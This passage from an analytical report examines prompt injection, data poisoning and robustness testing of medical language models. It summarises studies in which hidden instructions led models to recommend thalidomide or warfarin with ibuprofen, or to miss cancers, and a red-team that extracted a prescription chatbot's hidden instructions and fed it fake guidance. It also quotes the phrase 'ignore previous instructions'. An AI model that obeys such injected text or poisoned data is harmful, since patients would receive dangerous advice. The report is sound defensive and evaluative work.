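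Much of that reduction comes from ordinary software around the model. David C repeats the rule that a model reading text from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. Such limits do little for the medication assistant. It already cannot change records, and a patient can be harmed just by believing a wrong answer.

A device maker can also say when it will fix a flaw. If it postpones a fix, the FDA recommends that its submission include a plan that gives the expected release date, the vulnerabilities the release will address and how long the update will take to reach devices. A company that builds on someone else's model could hardly offer such a plan for prompt injection.

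Even when a developer fixes something, the fix may not hold. The pump's fix worked against every old message, including ones the testers had never tried. Developers often train language models to resist known attacks, but an attacker can then change the wording. David C warns against filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because there are endless ways to rephrase them. According to the *Technical Blog* of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier prompt injection attacks much better than the previous version had. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used to develop the attacks.

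A fix can also do harm. A developer could stop every attack by making the model refuse every request, but refusing or deflecting legitimate requests, known as over-refusal, can leave a patient without urgent advice. Testers therefore have to check after each fix that the model still answers ordinary questions.

Robustness test results are also harder to repeat. The pump should respond the same way whenever it receives the same message in the same state, so the company, an outside laboratory and a regulator can all confirm a finding, but a language model can respond differently to identical text. Rando and colleagues point out that many companies also offer their models only over the internet and change them without notice, so a second laboratory may unknowingly test a different model.

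Updating a model puts far more of the earlier test evidence in doubt than updating a device does. If the pump's maker changes the color of its screen, the tests of its message numbers are still valid. When a developer replaces or retrains a model, every earlier result is in doubt, because the new model may resist some attacks better and others worse. Anthropic reports an example in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model than Opus 5. On a fixed set of attacks compiled by Gray Swan, a security testing company, single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.4% against Opus 5. Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker trained on earlier Claude models. In coding tasks, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, when both models reasoned before answering and Anthropic had switched off its detectors for injected instructions. A company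 that moved from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 could truthfully report an improvement or a decline, depending on which test it cited.

Testers also attack more than the model itself. In about half of the coding runs on Gray Swan's fixed set, Anthropic's safety filters passed the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testers should therefore attack the whole system that the user uses, and record the version of each part.

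Like adversarial testing, a penetration test covers only what the testers thought of in the time they had, and researchers keep finding flaws in devices that passed one. But a device's maker can usually remove a known flaw and prove that it is gone, whereas the maker of a language model can usually show only that an attack has become less likely to succeed.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose testers make 300 attempts with one kind of attack, such as instructions hidden in web pages, and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.01. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that this kind of attack succeeds at most about 1% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same upper limit.

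An attack that succeeds 1% of the time is still a risk because an attacker can try repeatedly. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05% or less, and testers would need roughly 5,800 attempts without a success to show that it was. A program could make that many attempts fairly cheaply, but having clinicians read all the answers would cost much more.

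Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is often untrue of real attempts. Ten attacks repeated thirty times each give less information than 300 different attacks. The second calculation can also overstate the chance that an attacker who repeats one attack will succeed. When CAISI tried five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80%. With an independent 57% chance on every attempt, it would have been almost 100%. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks against Fable 5.1. With an independent 9.26% chance on every attempt, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once on every task, but it never succeeded on nine of them.

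These results suggest that success is concentrated in certain combinations of attack and task, which helps the defender if the attacker has to repeat one attack blindly but helps the attacker if he can rehearse. The seller of the supplement could subscribe to the medication assistant, try different hidden instructions in private, and publish only a version that works nearly every time. That version might account for only one in a hundred attempts in the company's tests, but every patient whose question brings up the seller's page would be exposed to it. Even an instruction that works only 1% of the time would produce about 100 bad answers if the assistant read the page for 10,000 patients, whether or not the outcomes were independent.

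NIST, the US standards agency, notes that real attackers also adapt their methods to particular targets and defenses. The 1% bound therefore applies only to the kind of attack the testers tried. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) made a similar point about a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the calculation above would put the success rate for such attacks below about 0.05%. Willison still would not use such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

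Rare failures matter even without an attacker, because a popular product answers far more questions than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of such failures. The method measures how likely each question in a small set is to produce the unwanted behavior, then uses extreme value statistics to predict how the risk grows as the number of questions rises, potentially into the billions. This could help a company predict failures among its ordinary users if future questions resemble past ones, but an attacker has an incentive to send questions that don't.

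### A robustness specification for each task

Testers can't try everything, so someone has to choose what they try. Xian and colleagues propose choosing in advance with a robustness specification, a list of the situations that testers must cover for a particular task. They contrast this with the common practice of testing any change to the input below a certain size, such as a maximum number of altered letters. That practice suits medical text badly, because changing two letters turns "hypotension" into its opposite, "hypertension", while a patient can rewrite a whole paragraph without changing its meaning. Xian and colleagues would rather test realistic problems, such as misspellings and mixed-up drug names.

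One of their two examples is a specification for a chatbot that helps patients get over-the-counter medicines. It has nine items:

- conversations of up to 12 turns
- specialized vocabulary, including the products of major drug companies
- missing patient information
- drug combinations, recommended quantities and dose limits
- adverse interactions and the patient's history
- stock and preferred providers
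- requests for prescription drugs, which the chatbot should refuse
- paraphrases and typing errors
- off-topic requests and drugs that don't exist

Xian and colleagues think testers could turn each item into a few quantitative tests. They want specifications to have the wider research community's backing and to inform regulatory standards.

The proposal also makes some of the problems that Rando and colleagues describe more manageable. Harm is very hard to define for a general-purpose model, but pharmacists could agree on what counts as dangerous advice about a blood thinner. The proposal is weaker in its choice of what to test. Under it, covering the problems that developers commonly expect in use is enough, and none of the nine items mentions a deliberate attacker, who will look for a problem the developers did not expect. A specification for clinical AI therefore needs items that give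 testers a goal and a certain level of access, and let them choose the method.

The following specification for the medication assistant includes such items.

| Property | What the testers do | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ask about common drugs, doses and interactions for which pharmacists have agreed on answers | Give the agreed advice, or admit that it cannot tell |
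| Stability | Misspell names, swap brand and generic names, rephrase questions, remove a page from a letter | Give the same advice, or ask for the missing information |
| Resistance to innocent errors | Repeat popular false claims and insist on them; upload an outdated prescription list | Correct the claim and keep to the correction; point out conflicts between records |
| Resistance to a hostile website | Control one of the three pages that the assistant reads, and revise it after each attempt | Give the same advice as with an honest page |
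| Resistance to a hostile document | Hide instructions in a letter that the patient uploads | Ignore the instructions and keep the patient's other records private |
| Resistance to a hostile user | Use role-play or a false professional identity to get dangerous advice | Decline the dangerous part and answer the rest |
| Avoidance of over-refusal | Ask urgent, legitimate questions that resemble attacks, such as a parent's question about an overdose | Give emergency advice immediately |

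The specification should also state the threat model for each hostile item. For the website, the company might assume that the attacker can subscribe to the assistant, see its answers and make 100 attempts, but cannot access the model itself or the company's servers. The testers should first ask every question without an attack. If the assistant already gives the wrong advice about the supplement, a wrong answer under attack doesn't show that the attack worked. They should report the number of attempts, the number of successes and the upper bound for each item separately, because an average over all the items could hide a serious weakness in one. A regulator deciding whether to turn any of these figures into a pass mark would face a legal question as well as a statistical one.

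The company would need to repeat these tests whenever its supplier changed the underlying model, so it would need to know about each change. It could ask for a contract that keeps the current version in place until the company has tested the next one. The supplier might refuse, and an older version may lack defenses against the newest attacks.

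## Experiments that attack medical language models

Researchers have tried several of the attacks in the medication assistant's specification on real language models, and most of the attempts succeeded. The models date mainly from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released newer ones, so the success rates are out of date. The experiments are still useful evidence of which routes an attacker could take and how easily someone can misread such tests.

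### Instructions added to a patient's message

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated patients consulting a chatbot. They wrote 12 scenarios, each with an attacker who wanted the model to recommend an unsuitable product. Five clinicians rated how much harm the advice could do. In the mildest scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to recommend red ginseng for a condition such as high blood pressure, and following that advice could delay proper treatment. In one of the worst, the attacker wanted it to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. Others involved oxycodone, an opioid, for a cough or a toothache.

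Each conversation had six turns. At the third turn, when the patient asked for treatment, a program added the attacker's instructions to the patient's message. The model gave its main recommendation at the fourth turn, and the researchers counted the attack as a success if that recommendation was unsafe. At the sixth turn they checked whether the model still gave the same advice. In the milder scenarios, the added text used details of the patient's case to make the product seem appropriate. In the five worst, it cited invented meta-analyses or guidelines.

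The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are smaller and cheaper than their developers' best models. They ran each scenario three times on each model with the attack and three times without it, which made 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 dialogues, or 94.4%. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each gave the unsafe advice in all 36 of their attacked dialogues. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36, and refused to recommend thalidomide all three times. Without the attack, the models gave unsafe advice in four of the 108 controls.

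The bad advice was still present at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues (69.4%). It persisted in 14 of 36 dialogues with Claude 3 Haiku, and in 30 and 31 with the other two models.

In October 2025, the researchers tested the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This time they simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, which added hidden instructions to the first message before the browser sent it to the developer's servers. They ran the attack five times on each model. It succeeded all five times against GPT-5 and Gemini, and four times against Claude. In the remaining run, Claude began to use the injected material and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide in the 15 runs without an attack.

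### Weaknesses in the study

Five runs are too few to estimate the attack's success rate precisely. Five successes out of five against GPT-5 give a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 100%, because a true rate of 48% would still produce five successes in a row about one time in 40. For Claude's four out of five, the interval starts at about 28%. Even a 28% success rate would be alarming for thalidomide in pregnancy, and the runs show that all three flagship models can fail. But they cannot show which model is safest, and they cover only one scenario.

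The 94.4% figure also combines harms of very different severity, so a reader who sees only that figure might assume that every success was as dangerous as thalidomide. Ginseng was the product in 45 of the 102 successful dialogues. Without the ginseng dialogues, the attack still succeeded in 57 of 63, or about 90%, so the high success rate doesn't depend on the mild cases.

The paper also probably swaps the labels on two of its results. It reports success in 33 of 36 dialogues with extremely high harm and 42 of 45 with high harm, but it lists five extreme scenarios and four high ones. With nine attacked dialogues per scenario, there should be 45 extreme dialogues and 36 high ones. The other results fit this explanation, because the only failures in the extreme group were Claude 3 Haiku's three refusals of thalidomide, which leaves 42 successes out of 45. Correcting the labels would raise the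 extreme group's success rate only from 91.7% to 93.3%. The count of unsafe answers in the controls is also inconsistent, since the total is four but the breakdown by scenario type has only one.

A more serious objection to the attack on the flagship models is that someone who controls a patient's browser can often change what the patient sees. He could let the model give a good answer and then replace it on the screen. No improvement to the model would prevent that, because the weak point is the browser.

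There are still reasons to attack through the model. It can adapt the false advice to each patient and answer follow-up questions, which the attacker would otherwise have to do. Lee and colleagues also mention plug-ins and other intermediaries, some of which might be able to change a patient's messages but not the page. And a safe assistant should not recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman with nausea, whoever wrote the message. But the experiment provides little evidence about hostile web pages, the threat that matters most to the medication assistant. Developers train models to give a user's message more authority than a document, so an instruction that works in a user's message may fail in a web page.

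Other researchers cannot easily settle these questions, because the full attack prompts are available only to journal editors and qualified reviewers on request. The restriction is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the test harder to repeat on newer models. The original researchers conclude that regulators should mandate adversarial testing.

### Hidden instructions in images and video

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, put malicious instructions into medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, photographs of skin and slides of tissue. The instruction told the model to describe the organ but say it looked healthy. Some versions were in large, clear letters, while others were tiny or almost the same color as the background. The researchers also tried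 putting the instruction in the text prompt or in an image that came before the patient's.

They made 594 attacks on four models. The table gives the share of answers in which each model failed to report the cancer.

| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

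None of these models was accurate enough to detect cancer reliably, even without an attack. The best one missed 17% of the cancers, even though the researchers had chosen images in which the cancer looked highly suspicious. A regulator would have had reason to reject a product built on any of these models for poor accuracy before anyone tested its robustness.

Hiding the text in low-contrast letters made some attacks weaker. Claude 3 Opus missed the cancer in 69% of answers when the text was clear and 14% when it was hidden. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate fell from 58% to 33%. GPT-4o and Reka Core did about as badly in both cases, which is more worrying because a doctor would be unlikely to notice the hidden text.

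The researchers then tried to defend the models by adding an instruction to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and doing both at once. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The ethical instruction cut the success rate of attacks on it from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Two members of the team later worked on a similar experiment with surgical video. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, gave four models 100 short clips and asked them, for example, whether there was bleeding or whether a gauze sponge was visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 80% of the time, but only 45% when the prompt contained a false instruction. Its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fell from 74% to 26%. The two other models, from OpenAI and Alibaba, both fell to 21%.

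False text on the screen also caused errors, especially if it stayed there for the whole clip. Text claiming that there was no bleeding could make models miss real bleeding, and text claiming the opposite could make them report bleeding that wasn't there. In clips without bleeding, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL dropped from 70% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was affected least, and its output occasionally included a warning that the text did not match the video.

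An attacker would have to get between the camera and the model, perhaps through the hospital's network. The FDA already recommends that device makers assume an adversary controls that network, so this attack would belong in the threat model of a connected surgical device. Signing the video cryptographically, as the infusion pump's maker did with its messages, would probably do more to stop this attack than retraining the model.

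### Dishonest instructions and poisoned models

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker more power, including, in one experiment, the ability to write part of the developer's instructions. They gave models summaries of real hospital notes for 200 patients and asked for advice, adding instructions such as to always list ibuprofen and warfarin among the drugs. Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking it with ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding.

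The attack raised the share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended a dangerous combination from 1% to 61%. The share rose from 0.5% to 81% for GPT-4, and from 3% to 86% for Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. Another instruction told the models to argue against the COVID-19 vaccine, and the share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended the vaccine fell from 88% to 6%.

These models followed the developer's instructions, as developers normally want them to. The experiment therefore simulates an attack by a dishonest company, or by an intruder on an honest company's server, rather than by a hostile website. Testing before sale offers limited protection against a dishonest company, because the company could submit one set of instructions for the test and use another afterwards.

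The researchers also poisoned models through fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new examples. They paired notes from 1,000 other patients with harmful answers and trained the models on them. Afterward, GPT-4o recommended the dangerous combination for 60% of the test patients, even though its instructions were now normal. A version trained on good answers recommended it for 0.5%.

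The poisoned model's exam results gave little sign of the problem. It scored 80.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and the clean version scored 80.8%. On PubMedQA, another benchmark, the poisoned model scored 61.2% and the clean one 67.7%, but a buyer without the clean version for comparison would not have known that 61.2% was low. Asking the model to prescribe for a few dozen patients would have exposed this attack immediately. Poisoning that affects the answers only when a secret trigger phrase appears would be much harder to find.

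Rewording the input before the model reads it cut the average attack success rate against GPT-4o by 33 percentage points for malicious instructions and 43 for poisoned training. For Llama 3.3, the reductions were only 6 and 17 points. An attacker who expected this defense could mostly defeat it by including reworded prompts in the poisoned training data.

Poisoning a model may take little corrupted data. NYU Langone describes an experiment in which corrupting 0.001% of a model's training data significantly increased the risk of harmful medical output. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough, however large the training set. The medication assistant's maker could not check the model it rents for poisoning.

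### False details and medical myths

Several well-known experiments called "adversarial" had no real attacker. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. They checked whether six models questioned the detail or elaborated on it as though it were real. The models elaborated in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and settings. An instruction designed to prevent this lowered the average rate from 66% to 44% and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

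A deliberate attacker could exploit this weakness, but a typing error or a patient who misremembers the name of a test could also trigger it. The researchers did not search for the details most likely to fool each model, so in the specification's terms they measured resistance to innocent errors. An attacker might succeed more than 82% of the time.

The same group then ran a much larger study of medical misinformation, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, lists three kinds of test material: hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and cases written by doctors. One false recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. The press release mentions nine models and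 over a million prompts, but HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* and other reports on the paper give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

According to Particle News, the models failed to challenge about 46% of false claims in clinical language, compared with about 9% of those in casual language. The researchers also presented each claim in a neutral form and with ten kinds of faulty argument, such as circular reasoning. Most of these arguments made the models less likely to accept the claim, as HealthExec reports, perhaps because they resemble what people post online. For the medication assistant, a false statement in a discharge letter is therefore more dangerous than the same statement in a patient's own words. Testers who used only myths from social media would underestimate this risk.

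### Average scores and severe failures

A model can score well on average and still fail badly in a few cases. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, who all work for the health care AI vendor John Snow Labs, tested 11 models on 690 medical scenarios and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.791 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for X-BAI. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973, with a median of 1, but scored 0 on at least one scenario, as did two other models. A pass mark based on the average would have let Claude Opus 4.1 through without anyone looking at its failure.

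The scores are far better than one would expect from the 94.4% success rate of Lee and colleagues' attacks, mainly because this test was easier. The researchers imitated common clinical mistakes by changing the wording, leaving out information or adding conflicting details, but they did not search for changes that would make a particular model fail. Their results therefore don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues, and a company should not cite them as evidence that its model resists attackers.

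The scoring also deserves some caution because GPT-5 made the first assessment of every answer, including its own, and came second with a score of 0.979. People reviewed only about 10% of the answers, though these included all the high-risk ones. Most of their corrections were in cases such as chest pain, suicidal thoughts and drug interactions, where GPT-5 had given too much credit to answers that sounded kind but left out an urgent step.

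In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tried to measure the severity of harm directly. Their benchmark has 9,697 items, of which 1,226 are prompt injections and the rest are ordinary or borderline questions. A judge model rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. They report how many attacks reach at least level 2, which they count as successful, and how many reach at least level 3, which they count as severe clinical harm.

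In tests of 13 freely downloadable models, the attack success rate and the severity of harm often diverged. A larger share of failures were moderate when the attack's instructions were in a retrieved document than when they were in the user's message. Defenses that reduced successful attacks did not always reduce severe harm. If regulators required a company to lower its attack success rate, it could comply by preventing many minor failures while leaving the dangerous ones.

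However, the benchmark's figures are uncertain. The judge model produced a usable rating only 72.8% of the time, and the main results count every unusable rating as unsafe, which can inflate the rates. The researchers chose this as the cautious option for a safety test. A different judge also ranked the models quite differently for severe harm from retrieved documents. Every test of a retrieved document gave the model the poisoned document directly, so the results don't account for how likely a search would be to find it.

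### The question of clinical plausibility

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, question whether experiments like these reflect medical practice. They reviewed 33 studies that tested the robustness of language models in medicine. They judged the scenarios clinically plausible throughout in 11 studies, mixed in three and implausible in 19. Their main complaint is that researchers have concentrated on attacks and neglected the incomplete records and ambiguous questions that doctors deal with every day.

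That complaint is fair, because an experiment with hidden instructions reveals little about how a model will perform in a normal clinic. But the review's definition of plausibility prevents it from showing that the attacks themselves are unrealistic. The reviewers counted a question as plausible only if a practicing clinician might ask it in routine work. They coded studies as implausible if they relied mainly on an intention to deceive, which was the reason for 15 of the 19. That group includes the studies by Clusmann, Yang and Omar, and an earlier version of the study by Lee and colleagues. Evidence about real attackers could not have changed the result, because the definition considers only what clinicians would ask in routine work.

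The replay attack on the infusion pump would be implausible by the same standard, because nurses don't record and resend encrypted messages. Chang and colleagues, who do not draw that conclusion, call adversarial tests essential for finding technical failures and want researchers to use them alongside tests of ordinary clinical situations.

For a deliberate attack, it is more useful to ask what the attacker would need to control and who could get that control.

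| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Who might be able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The patient's message on its way to the model | The maker of a malicious browser extension or plug-in |
| Clusmann and colleagues | A medical image before the model reads it | An outside imaging provider, a hospital employee, or someone who tampers with a disc |
| Zhang and colleagues | Video from the operating room | An intruder on the hospital's network |
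| Yang and colleagues, malicious instructions | The developer's instructions | A dishonest company, or an intruder on its server |
| Yang and colleagues, poisoned training | The examples used for fine-tuning | Someone who publishes an altered model for others to download |
| Omar and colleagues | One detail in a patient's case | Anyone who writes in the record, including by mistake |

Most of these attackers need access that an ordinary outsider lacks. The supplement seller in the medication assistant example needs only a website. Among these studies, only the *MPIB* benchmark tests something close to his attack, and it leaves out the step where the assistant finds his page. The most plausible attack on a patient-facing product is therefore among those with the least evidence from medical studies.

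### Newer models

The newest models in these injection experiments are the three flagships that Lee and colleagues tested in October 2025. Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, but the best model they tested came out in 2025. These studies can't establish how often the same attacks would work on the models patients use now.

Newer models have not always been more robust. Zhang and colleagues got better results from Gemini 2.5 Pro than from Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Yang and colleagues found Llama 3.3 easier to attack than the older Llama 2 models. They suggest that developers have improved their models' general abilities without dealing with the underlying weakness.

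More recent evidence addresses the related question of whether chatbots will write health disinformation for a user who asks for it. In an earlier experiment, researchers instructed five models to give false answers to ten health questions. GDN Online reported that four of them, including GPT-4o, did so every time, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than half the time. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (April 2026) reported that, of six consumer chatbots, Claude and ChatGPT resisted every attempt, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses.

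This looks like progress for ChatGPT, although the comparison is rough because the earlier researchers gave their instructions as a developer would, while the later ones used the public chatbots. Both experiments also concern a user who wants false material to spread, and a chatbot that refuses such a user may still follow an instruction hidden in a patient's letter. But the differences between companies in the April test show that better safeguards were already feasible.

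Developers publish prompt injection results for current models, but mostly for nonmedical tasks. Gray Swan's automated attacks on Claude Fable 5.1, for example, were in coding tasks. They succeeded far less often than Lee and colleagues' attacks, but the tasks and methods were too different to treat the gap as a measure of progress. Someone would have to repeat the medical experiments with new attacks to find out what the newer results mean for patients.

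### A prescription service in Utah

In December 2025, Utah's Department of Commerce launched a pilot with Doctronic, a startup whose AI system renews certain prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions without a doctor having to sign off directly on each renewal. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), this was the first time an AI system could legally take part in routine renewals in the United States.

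MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) describes how Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI, attacked Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026. The testers got the chatbot to reveal parts of its hidden instructions and learned that its knowledge ended in June 2024. They then gave it "new guidance", dated after that, from a medical authority they had made up. The chatbot had no way to check the guidance and accepted it.

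After that, it said that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended and that methamphetamine was an unrestricted treatment. It also gave the standard dose of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual dose for most adults. One of the testers told Axios that the targets were among the easiest he had ever broken. Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on January 23 and got an automated reply two days later that the problem was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on January 27 to say that the flaws were still there, and Doctronic closed the ticket again.

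Doctronic's main reply is that Mindgard attacked the wrong system. The company says that the Utah version takes the patient's medicines from medical records, can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. The Utah version covers a fixed list of 190 drugs, which excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News that a researcher might get the chatbot to say it will change a prescription, but "it's not actually doing it".

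If the system works as he describes, this is a good answer for prescriptions, and it matches David C's advice on prompt injection. Mindgard's founder conceded that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version exists. Only a test of the Utah system itself could show whether the limits hold.

Those limits do not protect people who simply ask the public chatbot for advice. Mindgard's testers were in no danger because they knew they were deceiving it, but a patient might find a convincing fake bulletin online and paste it into the chat in good faith. The press reports do not say whether that alone would have changed the advice. Axios also raised the possibility that a dishonest user could influence the medical summary the system writes. Outside Utah, a doctor reviews every prescription before authorizing it and would probably notice a tripled dose of OxyContin, but a busy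 doctor might miss a subtler change.

The state has defended the pilot partly on its accuracy. In April, when the board asked for the suspension, Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that, according to the Department of Commerce, the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. Critics pointed out that the finding had not been peer reviewed. Even if it had been, it would not show whether the system is secure against attack, because it describes ordinary use. Utah's Office of AI Policy told MedCity News that it had known about such risks before the pilot began, and that independent red teaming is valuable because it can reveal cases that don't come up in ordinary use. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the program still alarmed doctors, lawyers and public health experts.

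### Harm to patients

There appears to be no public record of a patient injured by a deliberate attack on a medical language model. The experiments used simulated patients, old records or stored images, and Mindgard reported unsafe text but no injury. Abtahi and colleagues describe eight ways poisoned data could harm patients, but label all eight as projections rather than documented incidents.

By contrast, good evidence shows that language models give harmful advice with no attacker involved. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya that used such a tool between July and September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, however, the tool led clinicians to remove a risk from their own first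 notes. The physicians counted risky recommendations, not injuries, but their review involved real patients, unlike any of the injection experiments.

The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. A patient affected by a hidden instruction would have nothing unusual to report, and general-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the reporting rules for medical devices. Attacks may in fact be rare because criminals have easier ways to make money from hospitals, such as ransomware. That could change as more patients rely on chatbots to choose medicines, since the sellers would have more to gain from influencing the answers.

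## When a general-purpose model giving health advice counts as a medical device

Section 524B's security duties apply only to products that are legally medical devices. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether a chatbot counts as one depends mainly on the purpose for which its maker offers it, and much less on what it can do.

### The US definition

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article whose maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or functions of the body. Software can meet this definition whether it runs on a phone or a remote server.

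The maker's intention is called the intended use. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that switches on a light. The app is a device if its maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients, but not if the maker offers the same code for lighting up objects in general. The FDA infers the intention from labels, advertisements, statements by the maker and its representatives, and the circumstances in which the maker distributes the product.

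Those circumstances can include the company's knowledge that people use the product for an unadvertised purpose. The FDA narrowed this rule in 2021. If a device already has the agency's authorization or is exempt from review, the maker's knowledge that health care providers use it in another way does not by itself establish a new intended use. That protection does not clearly extend to a chatbot that has never been through review and whose users are mostly patients, so it is unsettled how much weight a chatbot company's knowledge should carry.

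### Exclusions and enforcement discretion

In 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. According to the FDA, these are software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, storing or displaying data, and providing some types of clinical decision support.

The lifestyle exclusion covers software unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, such as an app that logs exercise. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA also chooses not to enforce the device rules for low-risk products that link a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease, such as an app that encourages habits that may help people live well with type 2 diabetes. A table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* shows that the legal basis differs. Congress excluded the exercise app by statute,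 but the diabetes app benefits only from the FDA's enforcement discretion, which the agency could reverse without new legislation.

Clinical decision support is software that helps someone make decisions about a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria from the statute, and software must meet all of them to escape the device definition:

- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
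- It works with medical information, such as patient records, clinical guidelines and published studies.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

Every product that advises patients fails the third criterion. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The agency also considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician would not have time to check the basis for its recommendations.

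In January 2026 the FDA said it no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had accused the agency of adding conditions not in the statute.

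The table gives examples from these documents and from a list that FDA keeps of software it chooses not to regulate.

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Not a device | A medical encyclopedia; an app that identifies pills; a tool that gives clinicians treatment options from guidelines and shows its basis |
| Possibly a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules | A symptom checklist that lists possible conditions; a report for patients on interactions between their medicines |
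| A device that the FDA oversees | An insulin dose calculator for patients; an alert for sepsis; software that interprets a heart tracing |

### The European and British tests

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring, prognosis or treatment. Regulators determine the intended purpose from the label, instructions, promotional material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. According to a recital to the regulation, general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in health care, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

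The EU has no equivalent of the American exclusion for tools whose reasoning a clinician can check. In a 2017 case involving Philips, the EU's Court of Justice held that when software that helps doctors prescribe uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses, that function is a medical device, even though it does not act on the body. The court was interpreting an older directive, but the current regulation keeps the same basic test. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug interaction warnings for clinicians among the functions that can fall outside its definition of a medical device.

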